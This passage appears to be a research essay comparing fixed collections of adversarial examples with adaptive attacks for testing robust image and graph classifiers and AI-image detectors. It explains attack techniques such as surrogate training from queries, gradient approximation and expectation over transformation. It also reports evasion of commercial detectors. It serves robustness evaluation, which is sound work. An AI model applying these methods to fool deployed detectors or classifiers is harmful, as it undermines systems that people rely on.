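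Part of each loss in accuracy could come from the patch covering 5% of the image. Pintor and colleagues repeated the test with random patches to separate this from the effect of the attack. Across the 127 models, accuracy with random patches was close to a straight-line function of accuracy on clean images. With the optimized patches, the models scattered further from the line, and the adversarially trained ones were above it, losing less than their clean accuracy would predict. This scatter makes the collection worth running, because without it a tester could estimate the result from clean accuracy alone. But Pintor and colleagues call the departure from the line slight, which means much of a model's score still reflects how good it is at ordinary classification.

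For the journal version of *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023) also printed the patches and took 90 photographs of them with a joystick, a sandal and a lemon. The printed patches hit their target class less often: SqueezeNet predicted the target class for 34% of the photographs, compared with 61% of the digital images. The printed patches could still reduce the accuracy of networks that weren't used to make them. MobileNet's accuracy on the three objects fell from 79% to 34%, although one model trained on extra data classified every photograph correctly. Three objects are too few to draw strong conclusions about printed patches in general.

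*ImageNet-Patch* reports all its accuracies as averages over patched images. The best of the 15 models scores 77.4%, so by the bound above, it classifies between 0% and 77.4% of the images correctly under all ten patches. The share is probably not close to zero, because the model gets some easy images right whatever the patch, but calculating it exactly requires the individual predictions.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the target model itself would measure its robustness more accurately, and that their ten patches cover only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

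### When a failure is a false alarm

The argument depends on the failures being real. A model can give the "wrong" answer on a stored input for reasons that don't count against its defense. If such false alarms were common and hard to detect, a failure would be much weaker evidence against the defense than the derivation implies.

**The true label may have changed.** If a patch completely covers a small object, a model that no longer recognizes the object hasn't made a mistake. With images, the tester can check for this by looking at a sample of the failures. They can also put a random patch in the same place. If the model fails on that too, the attack probably didn't cause the original failure.

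People can't tell by looking at a graph whether a change to its links has changed a node's correct class. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, using artificial graphs with two classes of nodes. They set the probabilities of links within and between classes, so they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after any change. For most nodes, the budgets common in the literature allowed many changes that made the other class more likely. The problem is worst for nodes with few links, because even a small budget can replace all their neighbours.

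They propose a check that uses a second, reference classifier. A perturbed graph counts as adversarial for a given node only if:

1. the model and the reference agree on the node in the clean graph;
2. the reference gives the same answer in the perturbed graph;
3. the model's answer changes.

On artificial graphs, the tester can use the best possible classifier as the reference. Nobody knows what that classifier is for Cora ML, so the tester has to choose a substitute, and the test result will depend partly on that choice.

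A forged citation doesn't change what a paper is about, so the old label is still correct. But if the altered data favour another topic so strongly that even an ideal classifier would switch, the failure is no evidence of a flaw in this particular defense. Sorting the test papers by how many of their own links the attacker changed is a simple way to see how much this matters. Papers in Cora ML have few links, so at the largest budget some will have mostly false neighbours, while others will have kept all of theirs. If the model also loses accuracy on papers with few changes, a switch in the ideal classifier's answer is unlikely to be the explanation.

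Out-of-date labels can also make a model look better than it is. Every graph network that Gosch and colleagues tested sometimes kept its old answer after the other class had become more likely. They call this over-robustness, and it counts as success in an ordinary test.

**A stored perturbation may exceed the claim's limits.** The derivation assumed that every stored version was within the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues insist that researchers should state exactly which attacks a defense is meant to withstand, because without stated limits either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could. An attack outside those limits may reveal something useful about the model, but it doesn't refute the claim.

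False alarms caused by inputs that exceed the allowed perturbation are the easiest to rule out. The tester compares each stored input with the clean original, counts the changed links or finds the largest change to any pixel, and drops the inputs that exceed the limit. They should also check the type of attack, because a failure on a poisoning graph doesn't refute a claim of robustness to evasion.

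By this standard, the ImageNet-Patch results for adversarially trained models do not refute anything their inventors claimed. Such models are usually trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel, such as 8/255, while a patch makes enormous changes to a few. Pintor and colleagues reply that real progress should show up against many kinds of attack, and that defenses have become too specialized to the usual benchmarks. That is a reasonable demand, but a model can fail to meet it and still be as robust as its inventors claimed.

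**The difference may be noise.** A trained model with no randomness always gives the same answer for the same stored image, so noise doesn't affect its measured failures on those images. Noise becomes a problem when the claim is about a training method, whose results vary with the random seed, or when a defense is itself random. For random defenses, Goodfellow suggests running each input several times and averaging the results.

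Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but picking the worst graph from those averages tends to give a score that is too low. Suppose a defense does equally well on eight stored graphs, and each measured average has a standard error of one percentage point. The lowest of the eight will typically be about 1.4 points below the true value by chance. The GCN's lowest score is also too low, so part of the error cancels in the comparison, but not all of it if the defense's results vary more from seed to seed. To avoid this, the tester can choose the worst graph with one set of seeds and then measure both models again with new ones. A defense that trails the GCN by one point in the first round but leads by one in the second hasn't clearly failed.

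## The case for fixed collections as a benchmark in their own right

Some researchers treat a model's score on a fixed collection as a measurement, even when the score is high, because it estimates how well the model would withstand an attacker who has no access to the model. If the collection is only a screen, a failure still counts against the model, but a pass is little evidence that it is robust.

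### Attackers who cannot see the model

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DAmageNet*, argue that white-box attacks pose little threat to people who use image classifiers, since an outsider can almost never get a network's full structure and parameters. An attacker could estimate the gradient from queries, but would need so many that the owner could easily notice. That leaves transfer attacks, and a collection of transferred perturbations is a sample of what an attacker using them would send.

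On this view, the score estimates something other than robust accuracy. Let $P$ describe how likely attackers are to use each possible surrogate $s$, and let $\delta_i^s$ be the perturbation they make on $s$ for image $x_i$. The quantity of interest is

$$\text{transfer accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i + \delta_i^s) = y_i\right]\right].$$

Unlike robust accuracy, this quantity can be estimated directly, because its formula has no minimum over all permitted changes. With 50,000 images, the standard error from the choice of images is at most 0.22 percentage points. The difficulty is $P$, because nobody knows which surrogates attackers use, and a collection made on one surrogate is a sample of one surrogate, however many images it contains.

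Testing every model on the same inputs also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models each classify about half of 5,000 perturbed images correctly. If each model had its own random sample, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If both models classify the same images, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, the standard error is about 0.45 points.

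The argument from secrecy applies only to models whose owners keep the parameters private, because anyone can download an openly released model and run PGD on it.

### One set of images for every classifier

DAmageNet is a collection of perturbed ImageNet photographs. The 2019 version has 96,020 images. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a second version with 50,000, one for each image in ImageNet's validation set.

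They made the second version by attacking a single surrogate, VGG19. Their attack works on heat maps, which mark how much each pixel contributes to a network's answer. Networks of different designs tend to produce similar heat maps for the same picture, so an attack on the heat map may transfer better than one on the answer alone. The attack minimizes

$$\log \lVert h(x, y) \rVert_1 - \log \lVert h(x, y') \rVert_1 - \lambda L(x, y),$$

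where $h(x, y)$ is the heat map for the correct class, $y'$ is the class that the network ranks second, and $L$ is the usual loss. In a trial with ResNet50 as the surrogate, perturbations from PGD fooled another network, DenseNet121, 68% of the time. The heat-map attack raised this to 78%, and to 91% when combined with a technique that also computes gradients on dimmed copies of the image.

The table gives error rates for some of the networks that Chen and colleagues tested. The clean error for 2019 covers only the images they used to make the collection.

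| Network | Version | Error, clean images | Error, DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2019 | 5.1% | 100.0% |
| ResNet152 | 2019 | 16.6% | 81.8% |
| Xception | 2019 | 8.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 2020 | 38.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet152 | 2020 | 28.7% | 86.8% |
| Xception | 2020 | 21.4% | 90.6% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 2020 | 22.9% | 82.2% |
| Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained on an ensemble | 2020 | 20.4% | 70.7% |
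| ResNeXt101 with denoising layers, adversarially trained | 2020 | 32.2% | 35.4% |

All 13 undefended networks in the 2020 test had error rates above 86%. Five of the six adversarially trained networks did only somewhat better, at 71% to 82%, but the sixth lost just three points. The collection is useful as a benchmark because it picks out one defense that behaves quite differently from the rest, even though it hardly separates the undefended networks from each other.

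The 2019 results are harder to interpret. Five of the 15 networks, of four different designs, had an error rate of 100.0%. Chen and colleagues write that they made the images without access to the networks they tested, but they left the description of their algorithm to a later paper. In the 2020 version, two of the five, Xception and NASNetLarge, have error rates of 91% and 86%. One possible explanation is that the five networks played some part in making or selecting the 2019 images, in which case their scores would not be transfer results. A benchmark needs to list its surrogates so that users can leave them out of the ranking.

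Chen and colleagues also suggest using DAmageNet for adversarial training. This conflicts with using it as a benchmark, because a network trained on the stored images may do well on them without being robust to new perturbations made in the same way.

### Shared graphs and a leaderboard

*DeepRobust* (2020) describes a software library of attacks and defenses that makes it easy to test a graph neural network on stored perturbations. According to its reference pages, the library offers altered versions of four graphs, including Cora and Citeseer. Its guide, *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples*, shows how to load a version of Cora that Metattack has altered at a rate of 5% and then train a GCN and several defenses on it. This takes a few lines of code, and the user doesn't have to run Metattack, which is slow on large graphs.

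According to DeepRobust's *Graph Dataset*, the stored graphs all come from one random split of the data, with seed 15. The paper that introduced ProGNN reports results for many models on these graphs, so a newcomer can compare a defense with published ones without rerunning them. But a single split, unlike the five in Mujkanovic and colleagues' collection, can't show how much a ranking depends on which papers were in the training set.

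The stored Nettack graphs target only test nodes with more than ten links, according to a maintainer's reply on GitHub (2021). In Pubmed, a network of medical papers, 1,860 nodes meet this criterion, and the collection uses a random tenth of them. Nodes with few links are usually easier to attack, so a defense may look better on these targets than it would on typical nodes.

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) argue much more explicitly for black-box testing in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*. They argue that in practice a model is usually already trained and its owner keeps it secret, so a benchmark should give the attacker no access to the model and perturb the graph only after training. Their attackers know the whole graph except the test labels, and may either change a limited number of links or add a limited number of new nodes. Zheng and colleagues consider adding nodes more realistic, because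 altering someone else's node requires permission to edit it.

Critics object that poisoning tests require attackers to keep the altered graph close to the original so that nobody notices. A defender who still has the original can train on it, and one who doesn't has nothing to compare the altered graph with. This is a fair objection to limits based on graph similarity, but it doesn't make poisoning unrealistic, because a defender who collects data from the public may never have had a clean version.

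The benchmark has five datasets of 2,680 to 659,574 nodes, and public leaderboards that score every attack against every defense. Most attackers make their perturbations using a surrogate model. Zheng and colleagues publish the trained models and the attack results, so others can reproduce the rankings with one command. The leaderboards are not strictly fixed collections, because researchers can add new attacks that change the scores.

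To score a defense, Zheng and colleagues sort its accuracies under the different attacks from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and compute

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}.$$

With five attacks and the clean graph, the lowest accuracy gets 67% of the weight, so the score falls between an average and a worst case. On the largest dataset, for example, an undefended graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, has an average accuracy of 64.5%. Adversarial training raises this average by only 3.4 points, to 67.9%. Under the strongest attack, which adds new nodes, it raises accuracy by 11.1 points, from 56.6% to 67.7%. The weighted score rises from about 59.4% to about 67.7%, which reflects most of this larger gain.

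These results also show why storing the perturbations is useful. Zheng and colleagues ran each attack ten times, and the undefended GAT's accuracy under the strongest one had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two groups that each ran the same attack once could easily report accuracies several points apart for the same model. If both used the same stored graph, their results would agree, although that graph might come from an unusually weak or strong run.

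A benchmark is mainly useful for ranking models, so it matters whether the ranking depends on arbitrary choices. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the ranking stayed nearly the same when they changed the attack budget, but it differed between datasets.

### Testing models that outsiders cannot open

A tester of a commercial service usually can't compute its gradients, but can still upload images. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection for testing one kind of service, detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. The collection contains 216,000 images, made by perturbing 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four image generators with three attacks, each at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255).

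The attack raises the average loss of seven surrogate detectors. Three are built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and the others use different designs. Perturbations made on just one detector fooled mainly closely related detectors. At 16/255, perturbations made on CLIP-based detectors hardly affected two detectors of another family, while those made on either of these two almost completely broke the other. An attack on the whole group is effective even if the attacker doesn't know which family the target belongs to.

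Eddoubi and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and at 0 the detector scores every real image above every generated one. They also attacked each of the seven detectors directly, which lets readers compare white-box and transferred results.

| Test at a budget of 16/255 | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, perturbed images |
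|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, white-box attack on each | 0.73–0.99 | 0.00–0.05 |
| The same seven, perturbations made on the other six | 0.73–0.99 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Five independently trained detectors, stored images | 0.70–0.93 | 0.15–0.67 |
| Four simple classifiers on pretrained networks, stored images | 0.82–0.89 | 0.65–0.75 |

On the seven detectors, transferred perturbations did nearly as much damage as white-box ones. Supporters of benchmarks could argue that the transferred results are more useful, because white-box attacks break every detector and so can't rank them. But the ranking partly depends on which detectors are in the group. When Eddoubi and colleagues test a CLIP-based detector, two of the six surrogates are also CLIP-based. The detector that held up best against transferred perturbations, at 0.36, works on tiny patches of the image and is not closely similar to any surrogate.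 Its white-box result is 0.00, so it probably did better because it differs from the surrogates, not because it is more robust.

The nine new detectors did much better on the stored images than the original seven did under transfer. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't run white-box attacks on these nine, so their results can't show how much vulnerability the collection missed. Some of the losses are also small enough that random noise might explain much of them. The four simple classifiers lost between 13% and 28% of their clean AUROC. In a separate control, random noise of the same maximum size lowered the seven surrogates' AUROC by an average of 10% to 16%, depending on the budget.

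Eddoubi and colleagues tested two closed commercial detectors on 50 generated images, with and without perturbations. Sightengine recognized 66% of the clean images as generated and none of the perturbed ones. HIVE's rate fell from 60% to 44%, a difference of only eight images. The sample is small, but anyone with an account could run this test.

Using a fixed collection also saves compute. Making the perturbations took eight hours on one high-end GPU, after up to 18 hours on four GPUs to retrain each detector that needed it. Running a new detector on the collection takes less than an hour.

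However, more realistic conditions can weaken an attack. RAID stores its images without lossy compression, while images on the internet are often JPEGs. Moderate JPEG compression reduced the AUROC loss of the three CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%. Anyone testing how a detector would perform on a social network should compress the stored images first.

Eddoubi and colleagues call RAID a benchmark but describe it as a "one-directional" test, in which a good result is encouraging but not conclusive. They expect to update it regularly as new image generators appear.

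### Whether white-box robustness carries over

If models that resist white-box attacks also resist black-box ones, the two kinds of test should identify roughly the same models as robust. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested this with 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers. It first compared an undefended ResNet50 with an adversarially trained one, at a budget of 4/255. The best attacks fooled the undefended network about 90% of the time, but none reached 17% on the adversarially trained one.

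They then tested nine networks from the RobustBench ranking (their abstract counts eight defenses) and added a fourteenth attack. The table compares three kinds of attack on seven of these networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks used for that ranking. Square is a black-box attack that makes random changes and uses the model's outputs to decide which to keep. The last column gives the best result of any attack that used only transfer.

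| Network | AutoAttack | Square | Best pure transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet50 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.1% |

The four networks at the bottom, which had more elaborate adversarial training, do better against all three kinds of attack. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. The agreement is only rough, since transfer results hardly differ between networks within each group. Transfer attacks also succeed so rarely that the failure rate under them does not indicate the white-box failure rate, which is 15 to 30 times higher.

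The transfer rates were low partly because the surrogates were undefended. When Djilani and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the success rate of one transfer attack on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. On an undefended ResNet50, the same switch lowered it from 49% to 18%. A collection meant to measure both defended and undefended models therefore needs surrogates of each kind.

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that white-box robustness does not automatically mean black-box robustness. They tested nine defenses that their inventors had mostly evaluated with white-box attacks. Against black-box attacks, seven of the nine raised accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

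Both findings can be true, because a white-box test can overestimate robustness. Let $r$ be a model's true robust accuracy, $\hat{r}$ its accuracy under a white-box attack, and $t$ its accuracy under a transfer attack with the same budget. No attack can push accuracy below the true worst case, so

$$r \le \hat{r} \quad\text{and}\quad r \le t.$$

This doesn't imply that $\hat{r} \le t$. If the white-box attack is strong, $\hat{r}$ is close to $r$, and $t$ can't be much lower than $\hat{r}$. But if a defense makes the gradients useless, $\hat{r}$ might be 60% even though $r$ is only 5%, and transferred perturbations could lower accuracy to 30%.

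The choice of defenses fits this explanation. Djilani and colleagues picked networks that had done well against AutoAttack, and nearly all of them rely on adversarial training. Mahmood and colleagues deliberately left it out. Their nine defenses compress or randomly transform the image, combine several networks, or change the architecture. One uses a discontinuous function that hides the gradient.

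One network from RobustBench combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one. It ranks second against AutoAttack, but seven of the black-box attacks worked better on it than on networks with ordinary adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network inside it is too similar to the attackers' surrogates. A benchmark of transferred perturbations can reveal this weakness, which the white-box ranking does not show.

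### An attacker who can send queries

The main objection to treating stored results as a measure is that an attacker doesn't need a model's parameters to adapt to it. Mahmood and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The attacker obtains some or all of the images on which the model was trained (between 1% and 100% of them in the experiments).
2. They submit the images to the model and record its answers.
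3. They train a surrogate on these answers instead of the true labels, so that it imitates the model, including its defense.
4. They run a white-box attack on the surrogate and send the resulting images to the model.

An attacker who can't query the defended model has to train the surrogate on the original labels, so the surrogate is the same whatever the defense is. Mahmood and colleagues call this attacker "the least capable adversary" and use it to measure a defense's best-case performance. A fixed collection is similar to this attacker because its makers finished their perturbations before the tested model was involved.

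The results for Square suggest how much this matters. This attack uses only the model's outputs, yet it fooled the seven networks in the table five to ten times as often as the best pure transfer attack did.

Chen and colleagues answered that owners would notice so many queries. That was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, since NIST reported in 2025 that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker could also spread these over several accounts. However, Mahmood and colleagues left out attacks that rely on queries alone because a little random noise in the input may be enough to stop them. Whether queries help an attacker therefore depends on the service, including how closely its owner watches for them. Zheng and colleagues' rules allow attackers a limited number of queries, so even their benchmark assumes a stronger attacker than a stored graph can represent.

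A stored set could still be a good measure if most attackers are this weak. Suppose that 90% of attempts on Swin-L use only transfer, 9% use queries and 1% use the model's parameters. The success rates in the table would then give an overall failure rate of $0.90 \times 1.1 + 0.09 \times 8.7 + 0.01 \times 26.0$, or about 2.0%. This is nearly twice the 1.1% that a stored set would suggest, although only 10% of attempts go beyond transfer. The shares in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to find out. They would also change over time, because attackers who fail with ready-made perturbations have a reason to try something better.

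## The case that only attacks designed for the model count

The inventors of a new defense can study a fixed collection and design the defense to stop the stored perturbations. A real attacker acts after the defense is built and can study it. The definition of robust accuracy follows the same order. It fixes the model $f$ before taking the minimum over $B(x_i)$, so the worst input can depend on every detail of $f$. Many researchers therefore accept a claim of robustness only if the model has survived an adaptive white-box attack.

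*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Stopping a few known attacks is weak evidence of that, especially if a defense's inventors had those attacks in mind. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that several graph defenses were developed this way. The inventors looked for a property that separates false links from real ones, often using the output of a single attack such as Nettack, and then built a filter for it, as in Jaccard-GCN.

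A model that withstands the worst attack by someone who has all its parameters will also withstand attackers who know less, so this test is useful even though giving the attacker that access may seem unrealistic.

### Ten detectors that caught known attacks

By 2017, several groups had turned from classifying perturbed images correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know about the detector and designs perturbations against the undefended network. The second has all the detector's parameters. The third knows how the detector works but has to train a substitute for it.

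One detector adds an eleventh class, "perturbed", to a network that classifies handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the first attacker's perturbations. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the network with the extra class, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to an image was only 10% larger.

The first attacker's perturbations could have come from a fixed collection, so the experiment gives a rough idea of how a screen would have performed. Six of the ten detectors did much worse against these perturbations than their inventors had claimed. The other four would presumably have passed, but tailored attacks defeated all ten. Two of the detectors did make attacks harder on simple datasets.

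### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design deprives gradient attacks of useful directions but does not remove the harmful inputs. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

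Suppose, for example, that a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. But the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker raise the pixel to 0.461, which the defense rounds to 0.5. The value the network receives then changes by 0.1, which is more than the budget.

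Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attacker runs the defense normally to get its answer, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step $g$ changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat it as if it did nothing: $\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)$, evaluated at $g(x)$.
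- **Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that alter the input at random. One gradient describes only one random version, so the attacker averages over many: $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla f(t(x))]$, where $t$ is the random alteration. This is known as expectation over transformation, or EOT.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long computations, such as a loop that cleans the image repeatedly. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than a million-billionth of it is left. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged.

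A defense can obfuscate its gradients even if its inventors didn't intend it to. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that some defenses obfuscate their gradients without showing these signs.

The new attacks reduced accuracy to 5% or less for five of the seven defenses, and to 9% and 55% for the others. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its inventors' claims. A defense can therefore pass a test based on adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, though the method scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds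 of perturbation and lowers accuracy on clean images.

### When inventors attack their own defenses

These results changed how researchers tested defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they attacked, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

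A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attack is no longer adaptive when reused this way and becomes a standard procedure.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the defenses' inventors had tried. Tramèr and colleagues stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient ascent with a well-chosen loss, partly because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. In complex defenses, they often found that only one or two components mattered and attacked those. They contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses. One group didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

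### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every model takes skill and time, and two people may do it very differently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a compromise. Their AutoAttack is a fixed bundle of four procedures, but it runs afresh on each model and needs no tuning:

1. A version of PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows and continues from the best point it has found.
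2. A second version does the same with a different loss.
3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.
4. Square uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries to the model.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change.

The second loss deals with a common cause of useless gradients. If a network's class scores are all multiplied by 1,000, its answers stay the same, but its confidence gets so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein instead use

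$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The factor of 1,000 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommend it as a "minimal test" for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

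In 2021, *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, made AutoAttack the standard test for its ranking, which then had more than 120 entries. To keep the test reliable, they excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices and models that run an optimization loop while classifying. Such defenses often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

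RobustBench still invites adaptive attacks on its entries, because inventors could otherwise tune their defenses to resist AutoAttack in particular. AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of one model in the ranking, even though the model met all three conditions. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Square had lowered accuracy much more than the gradient attacks had, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. Croce and colleagues ran Square again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. For each model, the ranking lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

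### A defense that did well against AutoAttack

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense inspired by human vision. The network receives four copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It then makes a separate prediction from each of many layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that perturbations that fool the last layer usually leave the earlier layers' predictions intact. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It rescales the scores and then takes, for each class, the third-highest score among the layers, so an attacker can't fool the network just by making one layer extremely confident in a wrong class.

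Without adversarial training, the best version of the defense kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under a form of AutoAttack designed for randomized models. The leading RobustBench entries had 73.7% and 42.7%. Perturbations made against the defense also tended to look like the class they imitated, which seemed to be another sign of robustness.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its published code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger models behind their best results, so the starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than their best. The table shows accuracy as Zhang and colleagues improved their attack. Each step from the third row to the sixth adds to the one before.

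| Attack (budget 8/255) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

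These results come from only 100 test images, so an accuracy near 11% has a standard error of about three points, but the drop from AutoAttack's figure on CIFAR-10 is 51 points.

The largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked this copy and tested the perturbed images on the real defense. CrossMax had hidden the gradient, but it gave little protection against perturbations found without it. A stored perturbation can get around obfuscated gradients in the same way, but here the surrogate was the defense itself with one component replaced, so no earlier collection could have included perturbations made from it.

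The case is weaker evidence against AutoAttack than it appears from the figures, because the defense makes random choices and RobustBench does not consider AutoAttack reliable for such models. The case does show that AutoAttack's version for randomized models was not enough.

The first version of the re-evaluation contained a serious error, which Fort (2025) identified in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in 20 rounds and measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow by up to 8/255 each round and reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table gives their corrected results. The original claim of near-zero accuracy was wrong, but the corrected attack still removed most of the apparent robustness.

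Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for his own attack on a stronger version of the defense. This doesn't contradict the 13.6%, since the model and attack were both different. He also argues that some successful perturbations change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two perturbed images with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same wrong class as the model. Two images are too few to estimate how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations resembled the wrong class.

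To avoid such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the perturbed images and use a separate program to test them on the original defense. Anyone can then check that the perturbations stay within the budget, and check the model's answers, without understanding the attack. The saved images are a fixed collection, but they were made for a single model.

### Seven graph defenses under adaptive attack

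In 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that almost none of the inventors of robust graph networks had used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defense being tested. They compared the results of such attacks on seven defenses with the results of a non-adaptive test, which used the graphs that did the most damage to an ordinary GCN at each budget.

Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, measured as a relative loss in the area under the accuracy curve (the RAUC for global attacks). A defense that seemed to have an RAUC of 20% would typically have had about 12%. The drop was statistically significant at the 5% level in 85% of cases, over the five splits of each network. The average includes SVD-GCN, which an adaptive attack broke almost completely, so a typical defense probably lost somewhat less than 40%.

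Under the strongest global attacks, almost half of the defenses did worse than the tuned GCN. Most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported.

Two features of the comparison make the result more damaging. The non-adaptive attack was probably stronger than those in most papers, because Mujkanovic and colleagues chose the best of several attacks at each budget. Many researchers have also refined attacks on the GCN over several years, while each attack on a defense was new. The GCN's measured robustness is therefore probably closer to its true value than the defenses' is, and better attacks on the defenses could show that more of them are less robust than the GCN.

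The strongest attacks also differed between defenses, so one set of changes is unlikely to work against every model. Attacks on GNNGuard added links between papers with very similar words, because GNNGuard gives little weight to links between dissimilar papers. Deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, although attacks on every model mostly added links.

On the network of 170,000 papers, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a defense that works like Jaccard-GCN. It beat the GCN against a non-adaptive attack but did slightly worse than the GCN against an attack that accounted for the filter. The result comes from only one random seed, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to small networks.

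### Designing an attack in six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues turned their experience into a general method:

1. **Understand the defense.** Find out whether it changes the graph, the training or the architecture, and what it assumes about attacks.
2. **Look for obvious weaknesses.** Try perturbations made on related models, or an attack that needs no gradients. This is where a fixed collection fits in.
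3. **Run a gradient attack on the defense itself.** Start with FGA, then move to PGD or, for poisoning, to Metattack or Meta-PGD.
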